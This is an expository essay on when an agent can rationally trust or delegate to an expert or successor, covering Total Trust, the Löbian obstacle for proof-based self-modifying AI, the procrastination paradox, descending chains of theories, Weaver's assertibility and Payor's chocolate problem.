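If you learn that the expert is at least 70 per cent confident of q, you should be at least 70 per cent confident too. The modesty that defeated Reflection is not a problem here, because a modest expert who learned that its credence was at least 0.7 would plausibly gain only information that favoured q. Applying the principle to "not q" gives the corresponding upper limit: if you learn that the expert's credence in q is at most t, yours should be at most t. The clock case violates the principle, because the position is certainly even if the evidence makes "odd" two-thirds likely.

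Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call this Simple Trust. They reserve the name Trust for a stronger version, also proposed by Dorst, which applies the same inequality to credences conditional on a further claim. Dorst had conjectured that if you satisfy Trust, you will be willing to let the expert decide for you. A computer search found a counterexample with three possible worlds, to which you assign credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those worlds respectively, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert expects to gain in every world, by 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. You satisfy Trust, but if the expert decided for you, they would always accept a bet that you want to refuse.

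Trust misses this because it concerns how likely claims are, and the bet has three different payoffs. Total Trust applies to any quantity X that takes a number in each world:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E(X) is the expert's expected value for X and E_π is yours. In words, if the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, yours should be too. In the example, you are certain that the expert's estimate of the bet is at least 0.3, but yours is −0.26, so Total Trust fails.

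### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues define a decision problem as a finite list of options, each with a payoff in every possible world. You can pick an option now, using your own credences, or delegate to an expert, who picks whichever option has the highest expected payoff by the expert's credences and your payoffs. They prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if, in every such problem, you expect delegating to do at least as well as any option you could pick yourself.

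Suppose first that Total Trust fails for some quantity X, so that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, you expect X to be less than t. Someone can then offer a choice between X and a fixed sum just below t. If the sum is close enough to t, the expert takes X when its estimate is at least t and the sum otherwise, and you expect X to be worth less than the sum in the cases where the expert takes X. You would therefore rather take the sum yourself than delegate.

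For the other direction, suppose that Total Trust holds but you expect some option to beat delegating. If every expert you thought possible expected that option to do no better than delegating, Total Trust would require you to agree. So at least one of them expects some option to beat delegating. A modest expert can expect this because it isn't certain what the expert will pick. Let t be the largest such advantage across all these experts and options. An expert who expects an option to beat delegating by t must rank that option highest, since a better one would have a larger advantage. This expert therefore picks that option, so its real advantage over delegating is zero. But Total Trust requires you to expect an advantage of at least t in this case, which is a contradiction because t is more than zero. This sketch assumes that each expert has a single best option. Ties require a much longer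 argument.

Suppose you think a plane is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An inspector will be 90 per cent confident that it is safe if it is, and 20 per cent confident if it isn't. She is modest, because she can't tell exactly how confident she is. If she could, she would know whether the plane is safe. Reflection fails because, given that her credence is 0.9, the plane is certainly safe. Total Trust still holds. Flying gains 10 if the plane is safe and loses 30 if it isn't, and cancelling is worth nothing. The last row of the table shows a different inspector, whose credence that the plane is safe is 0.2 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. She satisfies New Reflection too.

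| Choice | Plane safe | Plane unsafe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector decides | 10 (she flies) | 0 (she cancels) | 5 |
| Misleading inspector decides | 0 (she cancels) | −30 (she flies) | −15 |

Total Trust also depends on your own credences. Suppose you were already 95 per cent confident that the plane was safe, and the possible loss was 110 instead of 30. The first inspector would cancel even at a credence of 0.9, since she would expect to lose 2 by flying, while you would expect to gain 4. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust requires your credences to be a weighted average of the ones the expert might have, and 0.95 is outside the range from 0.2 to 0.9.

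They also show that you are open to a certain kind of Dutch book, one where the bets' payoffs don't depend on your later credences, exactly when there is some decision you would rather not leave to those credences. This suggests that the LSQ taker loses money because she will decide badly this evening, and that her beliefs this morning need not be at fault.

Total Trust can also be defined without mentioning decisions. You totally trust an expert if and only if you expect the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as yours, on every measure of accuracy by which people expect their own estimate to be more accurate than any other particular number. Expecting the expert to be at least as accurate on one popular measure, such as the squared error of the expert's credences, doesn't guarantee even Simple Trust.

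### Which decisions the theorem covers

The theorem is about trusting an expert on every question, but most people trust a weather forecaster only about the weather. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something. You would still do better to let her decide, but you wouldn't adopt 75 per cent as your own probability. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that their theorem also holds for trust on a single question, but they have proved only that willingness to delegate implies Total Trust.

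In terms of the formal definition of trust, the theorem covers edits that fix one option in advance, like "always A" and "always B" in the shop, but not edits that introduce a new rule. With even odds and a possible loss of 110, the inspector always cancels, so delegating is worth nothing and you have no reason to fix "fly" or "cancel" instead. But an edit that made her choose "fly" whenever her credence was 0.9 would be worth 5, so you would prefer it.

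In these problems, deferring affects the outcome only through the option the expert picks. Each payoff depends only on the option and the world, and you give each world the same probability whether you delegate or not. If passengers cancelled bookings worth 6 on hearing that the inspector would decide, delegating would be worth −1 and you would do better to cancel the flight yourself, even though your opinion of her judgement would be the same.

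The theorem does not cover Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that edits itself before the prediction changes the probability it gives to the opaque box being full. The agent may pay for the edit even if it expects its later beliefs about the boxes to be at least as good as its present ones.

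## Why a proof-based agent cannot vouch for its equal (2013)

An agent that delegates because it expects a better average payoff accepts that the trustee will sometimes choose badly. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that accepts no such risk and acts only on proofs. This agent can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

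The agent has a goal G and a theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action will achieve G. One available action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

Suppose that G is for the shop's account to stay in credit. Write Good(b) for the claim that action b keeps it in credit. On Monday the program considers building a successor to place Thursday's order. (If the successor finds no proof, it orders nothing, which we can assume is harmless.) By reading the successor's code, the program can prove this for every action b:

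1. If the successor takes b, then T proves Good(b).

To approve the successor, it needs something slightly different:

2. If the successor takes b, then Good(b).

The obvious way to get from the first line to the second is a third:

3. If T proves Good(b), then Good(b).

*Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a researcher who had worked on this problem at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Fallenstein said that the third line seems perfectly reasonable, since we trust T's proofs ourselves and would otherwise have given the program a different theory. But an agent that acts only on proofs in T can't rely on our trust in T and needs a proof of the third line in T itself.

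### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. So unless T proves P, it cannot prove that a proof of P would be correct. It can do this for 2 + 2 = 4, which it proves.

A theory of arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs because a number can encode a proof. Write □P for "T proves P". The argument uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because checking a proof is a calculation.
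- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q, because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together give a proof of Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, there is a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". More exactly, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

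1. L → (□L → P), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □P, from line 3, because the third fact supplies □□L.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the supposition that □P → P.
6. L, because line 5 is what L says.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof works for any sentence P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent, since a theory that proves 0 = 1 proves everything. If T proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

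### From the theorem to the obstacle

Suppose T proves "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)" for every action b, including ordering ten thousand crates, which would bankrupt the shop. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that this order keeps the account in credit. T proves the same of every other action, so the agent's rule no longer forbids anything. If T also proves that the order would overdraw the account, T is inconsistent.

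The program can't avoid this by proving that the successor will never place the disastrous order, unless it can show that the successor would find some other proof first. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the order is good, so ruling out the order would otherwise require proving that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

The program could instead run the successor's search itself on Monday. If it found a proof that ordering one crate from supplier A was good, it could check the proof and approve the order. The third line would then hold for that action, because T would already prove Good(b). But this requires predicting what the successor will do, which violates the Vingean principle.

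Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. The Monday run also faces it if it leaves its code unchanged and lets the Thursday run choose. Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't avoid the obstacle, because that theory proves everything T proves. If T could prove that all the stronger theory's proofs were correct, it could prove the same of its own.

### Handing down a weaker theory

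An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the weakest theory that is good enough for the shop's work. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P, including general claims about numbers. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If an agent uses T₁ and its successor uses T₀, the third line is one of the agent's axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because T₁'s added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁ itself.

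An agent that starts with T₃ can build a successor with T₂, which can build one with T₁, which can build one with T₀. The last agent can't approve another successor that is good enough for the work. A chain that starts with T_n ends after n steps. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the paper, called this "telomere shortening", after the chromosome caps that shorten as cells divide.

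Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not the single statement that covers every height. The theory one level up can prove that statement because it adds the assumption that PA's proofs are correct. So an agent may be able to approve a plan that its successor could not.

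Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't stop the chain of successors from ending. An agent could use a theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest, and so endorse the proofs of any one of them. But it has to give its successor a particular one, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and the chain would then end a million steps later. Levels beyond all the finite ones can be numbered with infinite ordinals, but every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain would still end.

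Another commenter on the post corrected a footnote in the draft which said that only stronger theories can prove weaker ones consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. Agents still can't alternate between two such theories, with each agent approving a successor that uses the other theory. Suppose theory A proves that B's proofs are correct, and B proves that A's are. Then B proves that A is consistent. A can prove that this proof exists and also proves that B's proofs are correct, so A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, A is therefore inconsistent.

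Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find technical ways to stop the theories from weakening, at the price of some strange beliefs.

### Continue, quit or explode

A simple game shows what the obstacle can cost an agent. Agents 1, 2, 3 and so on choose in turn between three actions. Quitting ends the game and is worth 0 to the agent that does it. Exploding ends the game and is worth −10. For agent n, the value of continuing is

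(½)ⁿ + the value to agent n + 1 of its own choice

For agent 1, the possibilities include these:

| Agent 1 | Later agents | Payoff to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | No choice to make | 0 |
| Explodes | No choice to make | −10 |
| Continues | Agent 2 quits | ½ |
| Continues | Agent 2 explodes | −9½ |
| Continues | All continue | 1 |

Suppose that every agent reasons in PA and works through the target payoffs 1, 0 and −10 in that order. For each target, it considers exploding, then continuing, then quitting. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof that the payoff will reach the target.

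Agent 2 therefore begins by looking for a proof that exploding is worth at least 1. Exploding is worth −10, so PA contains no such proof if it is consistent, and agent 2 won't explode. But agent 1 can't prove that agent 2 won't explode, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent. So agent 1 finds no proof that continuing is worth at least 0. It does find a proof that quitting is worth 0, so it quits.

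Agent 2 would have quit for the same reason, so agent 1 would have got ½ by continuing. Agent 1 gives this up to guard against something that could happen only if arithmetic were inconsistent.

Giving each agent a weaker theory than the one before works for a limited number of steps. Suppose that T₀ is PA, agent 1 uses T₃, agent 2 uses T₂, agent 3 uses T₁ and agent 4 uses T₀. The first three continue, because each can prove that the next one's proofs are correct. Agent 4 quits, so agent 1 gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = ⅞. If agent 1 starts with Tₙ instead, it gets 1 − (½)ⁿ. The loss is small because the rewards halve at each step. If every step were worth as much as the first, the agents would miss most of the value of a long game.

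The agents can do better with the same theory if they search for proofs in a different order. Let each agent n begin by looking for a proof that continuing is worth at least (½)ⁿ, and suppose that PA proves they all do this. Let C be the claim that every agent continues. If PA proves C, it also proves that continuing is worth twice this target to each agent. Every agent's first search then succeeds, so every agent continues and C is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, which prevented trust in the first version of the game, PA then proves C, and all the agents continue.

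This works because the agents no longer need to rule out a contradiction in PA. If PA were contradictory, it would prove whatever an agent looked for first, and the agent would continue anyway. An agent could even look first for a proof that quitting reaches a positive target, since if agent 2 quit by mistake, agent 1 would still get ½. But trust fails again if the agents have to consider exploding before continuing. This trust is fragile because it depends on the order in which the next agent searches for proofs, even though its goal and theory are the same.

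### Agents that do not act only on proofs

Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that no practical AI system will be able to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, and she called the proof-based agent a "toy model". But she had two reasons for thinking the obstacle might still matter.

First, Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference. Tarski showed that a powerful formal language can't define which of its own sentences are true, and Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Fallenstein said that similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so she doubted the problem would disappear by itself.

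Her second reason is reliability. If an AI system rewrites itself a billion times, an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals at each rewrite makes failure almost certain. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would keep the total risk to about 1 per cent. Experiments can't establish such a low risk for situations that nobody can yet simulate, and machine-checked proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that could. She expected a system to use proofs to reason about its own code on ideal hardware, and probabilities to reason about hardware faults and the rest of the world.

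Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would rather use martingales, statistical processes in which failures at different steps are correlated. The risk doesn't build up with each new proof either, because if T's axioms are true, every correct proof in T has a true conclusion. Fallenstein accepted that martingales could allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need near-certainty.

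Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove facts about many useful classes of them. The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid because it affects the very successor that the agent wants to build. An agent could restrict itself to successors that are easy to verify, such as programs with a small, fixed number of states. That may be enough for a single rewrite, but it doesn't cover a successor that will go on to choose its own rewrites by an open-ended search for proofs.

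A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why the paper framed the problem as one about self-modification. Any agent that plans has to rely on its later choices, so people building capable AI might have to solve the problem even if they didn't care about safety. Evolution produced humans, who can plan, without using proofs. The reply was that evolution never had to make planning extremely reliable. I find the objection strong, and the reply persuasive only if a system must keep its goals through a very large number of rewrites.

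Another participant gave an example that doesn't involve a rewrite, in which an agent can accept $10 to kill itself. If it can prove the value of the $10 but can't prove that its future choices will do any good, it has a reason to accept, much as agent 1 has a reason to quit. The participant also thought that probabilities soften the impossibility proofs, but that nobody yet had the corresponding possibility proofs.

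### What the 2013 paper was meant to show

In the comments, the paper's supporters described it as a first attempt to state precisely how a decision rule could reproduce itself, using a model simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. They denied that it was a design for an AI system or a prediction that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building one. One wrote that anyone able to build a safe AI system would, by default, not have been troubled by the obstacle.

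Yudkowsky compared the model to a program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Describing such a program is far from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who can't describe it is confused about chess. He inferred that anyone who can't solve the paper's simple problems must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. One otherwise sympathetic commenter thought this too strong. The comparison does seem to assume that a practical method for keeping goals stable would be a limited version of the ideal one, when it might work quite differently.

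MIRI later described the connection with logic more modestly. In a 2016 document, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, summarised MIRI as expecting practical reasoners to be "meaningfully analogous" to logical ones and so to face the same obstructions. MIRI replied that the systems it had in mind needn't resemble theorem-provers more closely than humans do.

In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had extended their model to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They called their extension to probabilities and expected utility "very crude" and left open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

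One difficulty is that a high probability, unlike a proof, can fall when an agent learns more. A parent that approves every action its successor will consider 95 per cent likely to succeed may have evidence against some of those actions. Another difficulty is choosing a rule for accepting actions, since a limited agent can't find the best of all possible ones. If it accepts any action whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold, it may approve a successor that barely passes when it could have built a much better one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program should switch to new code once it can prove that switching is better than continuing to search, but Yudkowsky considered this rule underspecified.

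Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not create the same obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, he did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties over time.

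## Attempts to restore trust among proof-based agents (2013–2025)

An agent that gives each successor a weaker theory eventually runs out of theories good enough for its work. To avoid this, it would need a way to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that its successor's reasoning is sound too because the successor reasons the same way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted agents to be able to reason roughly like this. But an agent that can use this argument without limit may never get anything done.

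### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

Suppose the agent may assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If it waits now, its later self will either press the button or wait because it has proved that a still later self will press it. The agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

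This is the *procrastination paradox*. By Löb's theorem, a theory that assumes its own proofs are correct is inconsistent, so an agent using one unsurprisingly goes wrong. But the argument about the button requires only that an agent have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, and hardly depends on formal proof, so Fallenstein and Soares expected similar trouble in other kinds of agents.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button because it can't prove that its later self's proofs are correct, and so can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

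A deadline also removes the paradox. If only presses up to step 10 count, the agent at step 10 cannot leave the job to a later one.

### Theories that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper included an infinite chain of theories, called the "waterfall", in which each theory proves that all the next one's proofs are correct. The definition is circular because each theory's axioms mention the theory after it. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mostly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition.

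These theories are consistent but prove some false statements, which is possible because a false axiom need not lead to a contradiction. For example, PA can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory.

The button example shows why the waterfall must fail. Suppose agent n uses the nth theory and presses the button unless it can prove that some later agent will. It can prove that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It can also prove that agent n + 1's proofs are correct, so it concludes that some later agent will press the button, and it waits. Every agent does the same, so nobody presses the button and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

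An infinite chain of theories that prove only true statements therefore needs a more limited kind of trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that she worked out with Paul Christiano. Call the theories F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each Fₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

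A mechanical check can determine whether a particular number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes one, so each Fₙ can check its own n and prove that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The condition about ZFC keeps PA from proving the general statement that every Fₙ proves the next theory consistent. If PA could prove it, a Löbian argument would show that F₀ is inconsistent. PA can check each n separately, but it can't prove the general statement because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent.

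To show that F₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of Fₙ adds nothing because its condition is false, so Fₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to F₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then F₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if F₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

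Suppose F₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So F₀ is consistent as long as ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because if F₁ had a contradiction, F₀ would prove both that F₁ was consistent and that it wasn't.

An agent that uses Fₙ can prove only that its successor's theory is consistent, but this is enough when the goal is to prevent something from ever happening. Suppose the successor proves that the shop's account will never be overdrawn, and this is false. Then the account is overdrawn on some day. If a computer could in principle calculate everything up to that day, the calculation would give a proof of the overdraft in the successor's theory, making the theory inconsistent. Since the first agent has proved that the theory is consistent, it can rely on the successor's proof.

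The same argument doesn't work for "someone will eventually press the button", because if nobody ever does, the events of any single day can't prove that nobody will. The agent therefore can't approve a successor based on proofs like this, which is how the chain avoids the paradox.

Each theory still proves some things that the next one doesn't, including that the next one is consistent. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so from some point in the chain onwards all the theories have the same strength by this measure. An agent that starts there can therefore have an unlimited line of successors.

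Stronger forms of trust are again limited. The property of 2-consistency is stronger than consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the known result that no program can list an infinite chain of sufficiently strong theories that are all 2-consistent and each prove the next one 2-consistent.

### A suggester and a verifier

The agents described so far act only if they can prove that an action achieves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares weaken this requirement with an agent that has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for every observation, and a *suggester*, which looks for a better one. The suggester can be a clever program that nobody fully trusts, but it must supply a proof that the expected utility of its proposed action is at least as high as that of the default. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the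 proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

In the shop, the default could be to order from supplier A at £100. If supplier B offers a price of £60, the suggester proposes ordering from B and proves that this is at least as good as the default. If the suggester proposes ordering ten thousand crates but gives a faulty proof, the verifier rejects the proof and the program orders from A. As long as the theory proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well as its default.

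Suppose the suggester now proposes a rewrite that keeps the agent's design but changes its parts. The agent can approve it by proving that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one and that the new agent will do at least as well as that new policy. The second claim depends on the new agent's proofs being correct, so the Löbian obstacle returns. An agent that starts with T₇ and passes T₆, T₅ and so on to its successors can justify only seven rewrites.

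The theories F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on also become weaker, but they never run out, so they allow an unlimited number of rewrites. The agent must then compare its options in a way that a finite calculation can refute if the comparison is wrong. Fallenstein and Soares do this by discounting later steps. Suppose that each step is worth between 0 and 1, and that the first step has weight 1 and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If a rewrite is worse than the default by 0.01 in total, the steps after step 8 can add at most 1/128, or about 0.008, which is too little to close the gap. A calculation that covers enough steps will therefore show that the rewrite is worse.

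Discounting also makes it provable that waiting forever is a mistake, because an agent that never presses the button does worse than one that presses it now. But this method doesn't work for an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a program that switches to new code when it can prove that switching is better. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, its fallback policy is to carry on as a Gödel machine. It faces the Löbian obstacle if it considers rewriting itself into another machine that uses the same theory. It also can't prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a later version of the machine might "verify" any policy, including, by luck, the best possible one.

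In the abstract of their 2015 review, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares called proofs the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason abstractly about a successor.

### May an agent act on a peer's report?

The problem is simpler when the other agent only reports what it has proved. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver considers a machine that will take an action once it has proved some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can prove that A is provable, but because of Löb's theorem it can't generally infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the check is certain to succeed. Weaver calls this the problem of *naturalistic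 trust*.

The machine has the same problem with its own work. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself may be too long to write out.

One remedy is to let the machine act if it proves A, or proves that A is provable, or proves that it is provable that A is provable, and so on. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), Fallenstein describes a gap in this rule. Suppose the assistant uses the same rule to decide which sentences to display. When A appears on its screen, the machine learns that the assistant proved one of these statements, but not which one, so it still can't act. The machine can act if the assistant also displays which statement it proved.

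Fallenstein uses a parable to suggest that the machine is right to withhold trust. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem, which she heard from her thesis advisor. She has established that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and states only what she has proved. The advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor and accepted it for the same reason. In the story, the past is infinite and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Everyone in the chain has a justification for the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it.

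If a chain of reports could justify a theorem that nobody had proved, it could justify 0 = 1 just as well. Fallenstein concluded that something must decrease at each step back along the chain, so that it eventually reaches someone who proved the theorem directly. This can be the strength of the theory or a number attached to each report. With numbered reports, a report marked 1,585 may depend on one marked 1,584, and so on back to the original proof, even if everyone uses the same theory.

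Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that such chains could occur only in an infinite world. She thought the world was probably finite too, but standard mathematics can describe infinite ones. If a rule for trusting proofs failed in an infinite world, the failure might yield a proof of a contradiction.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues instead that an agent that acts on its proofs must already believe, outside the formal theory, that the theory is sound, and that it can apply this belief to a proof from any source. This would let the machine act on its assistant's report. It's less clear that this helps with a successor that also acts on such a belief, because the first agent would have to trust the theory and the belief together. If it treats the two as one larger theory, it faces the obstacle again.

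### Weaver's weaker notion

Two of Weaver's cases remain unsolved even when reports come with numbers. In one, the machine may act if A(n) is true for every number n. It proves that each A(n) is provable, but it can't conclude that they are all true. In the other, it proves "either A is true or A is provable". Either possibility seems to justify acting, but the machine hasn't proved either one separately.

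Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that all its theorems are true, so Weaver uses a weaker notion than truth. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms allow an agent to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. By accepting the reverse inference, the agent would endorse every justification, including any that relied on that inference. Weaver also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

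With these limits, the theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It can express the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" without contradiction. It refutes the sentence, but can't then prove that the sentence isn't assertible.

Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if proving A would allow the machine to take an action, proving that A is assertible also allows it. The machine can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof, because anything the assistant proves is assertible. If each A(n) is provable, then each is assertible, and by one of the axioms "A(n) for every n" is assertible too. If A is either true or provable, it is assertible.

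The machine still doesn't conclude that A is true, so the safety of the rule depends on the axioms of the underlying theory. Weaver shows that if these axioms are true statements about arithmetic, the machine will never prove that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because if the underlying theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the machine proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

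The rule also covers only reports about particular sentences, but a machine that hands over its decisions has to approve in advance every judgement the second agent might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to forbid the second agent to act, so that it can only prove theorems and report them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The shop's program could install a much better search for proofs, but it would have to keep the original code that places orders and could not install any successor that placed orders itself.

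### Trust up to an unspecified level

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second way to build an endless line of successors that act was *parametric polymorphism*, named after the programming term for code that works for any type of data. A chain of theories such as T₇, T₆ and T₅ ends because some agent has to choose a definite level. Parametric polymorphism leaves the level as an unspecified number, κ, so a successor one level lower also has an unspecified level.

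Weaver gives his own version, which uses assertibility. The theory has symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms that say only that each is one more than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes success assertible at κ₁ removes, which means that "it is assertible that" comes κ₁ times before "the goal is achieved". The second agent's rule is the same, but with κ₂. The first agent can approve the second as follows:

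1. If the second agent acts, it has proved that its action makes success assertible at κ₂ removes.
2. Everything the theory proves is assertible, so it is assertible that success is assertible at κ₂ removes.
3. This makes success assertible at κ₂ + 1 removes, which is κ₁.

The first agent must also prove that the second will act in some way. The second can then approve a third, and so on, all using the same theory.

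No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms about κ, since counting down from any number eventually reaches zero. But any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. For example, the first hundred hold if κ₁ is 100, κ₂ is 99 and so on. The theory is therefore consistent. Weaver found Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but similarly "nonstandard", and thought this was probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

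The agents also give up some assurance, since each proves only that success is assertible at an unspecified number of removes, not that its action achieves the goal. The first agent can't use this argument to approve an agent whose rule uses κ₁ instead of κ₂, because success would then be assertible only at κ₁ + 1 removes.

Weaver's construction also does not stop the agents from procrastinating. Activating the next agent counts as acting, so every agent could do only that.

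### The chocolate problem

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor returned to the original obstacle with a small example. People can ask a program whether it would like chocolate, or show it another program's code and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program and every program in any chain of successors should always accept chocolate. The program should also accept a broad range of successors.

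*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes an earlier proposal, a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor if PA proves that the successor also says yes to chocolate and accepts no program that the original would refuse. The program can accept an exact copy of itself, but it refuses any successor that accepts even one additional program, however safe.

Payor begins with a more direct rule, modelled on programs that cooperate when they can prove things about each other. A program is *good* if every program in every finite chain of successors that starts with it accepts chocolate. Equivalently, it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor's first program, Bot, accepts chocolate and accepts Y exactly when its theory T proves that Y is good (□good(Y) in the earlier notation).

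If T proves only true statements, Bot is good. But to accept itself, Bot needs a proof of this in T, and so a proof that for every program Y,

□good(Y) → good(Y)

Some program Y refuses chocolate, and T proves that Y isn't good. For this Y, the line reduces to "if T proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true." By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent, so Bot refuses to accept itself.

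Payor then changes the definition. A program is *good in the new sense* if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the new sense. NewBot says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves new-good(Y). To accept itself, it needs a proof that for every Y,

□new-good(Y) → □new-good(Y)

This is trivially true, since both sides are the same, so NewBot accepts itself.

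Bot requires a proof now that all its later successors will be safe, whereas NewBot requires a proof that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof that the successor is good in the new sense. T never proves that these later proofs are correct. If they are, one can follow any chain of successors step by step and conclude that every program in it accepts chocolate. But this conclusion requires trust in T from outside, which the people who run NewBot have to supply.

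The new definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about what T proves, so Gödel's method for self-reference can construct it. A reader objected that there might be many versions of the definition, and that programs using different versions wouldn't trust each other. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

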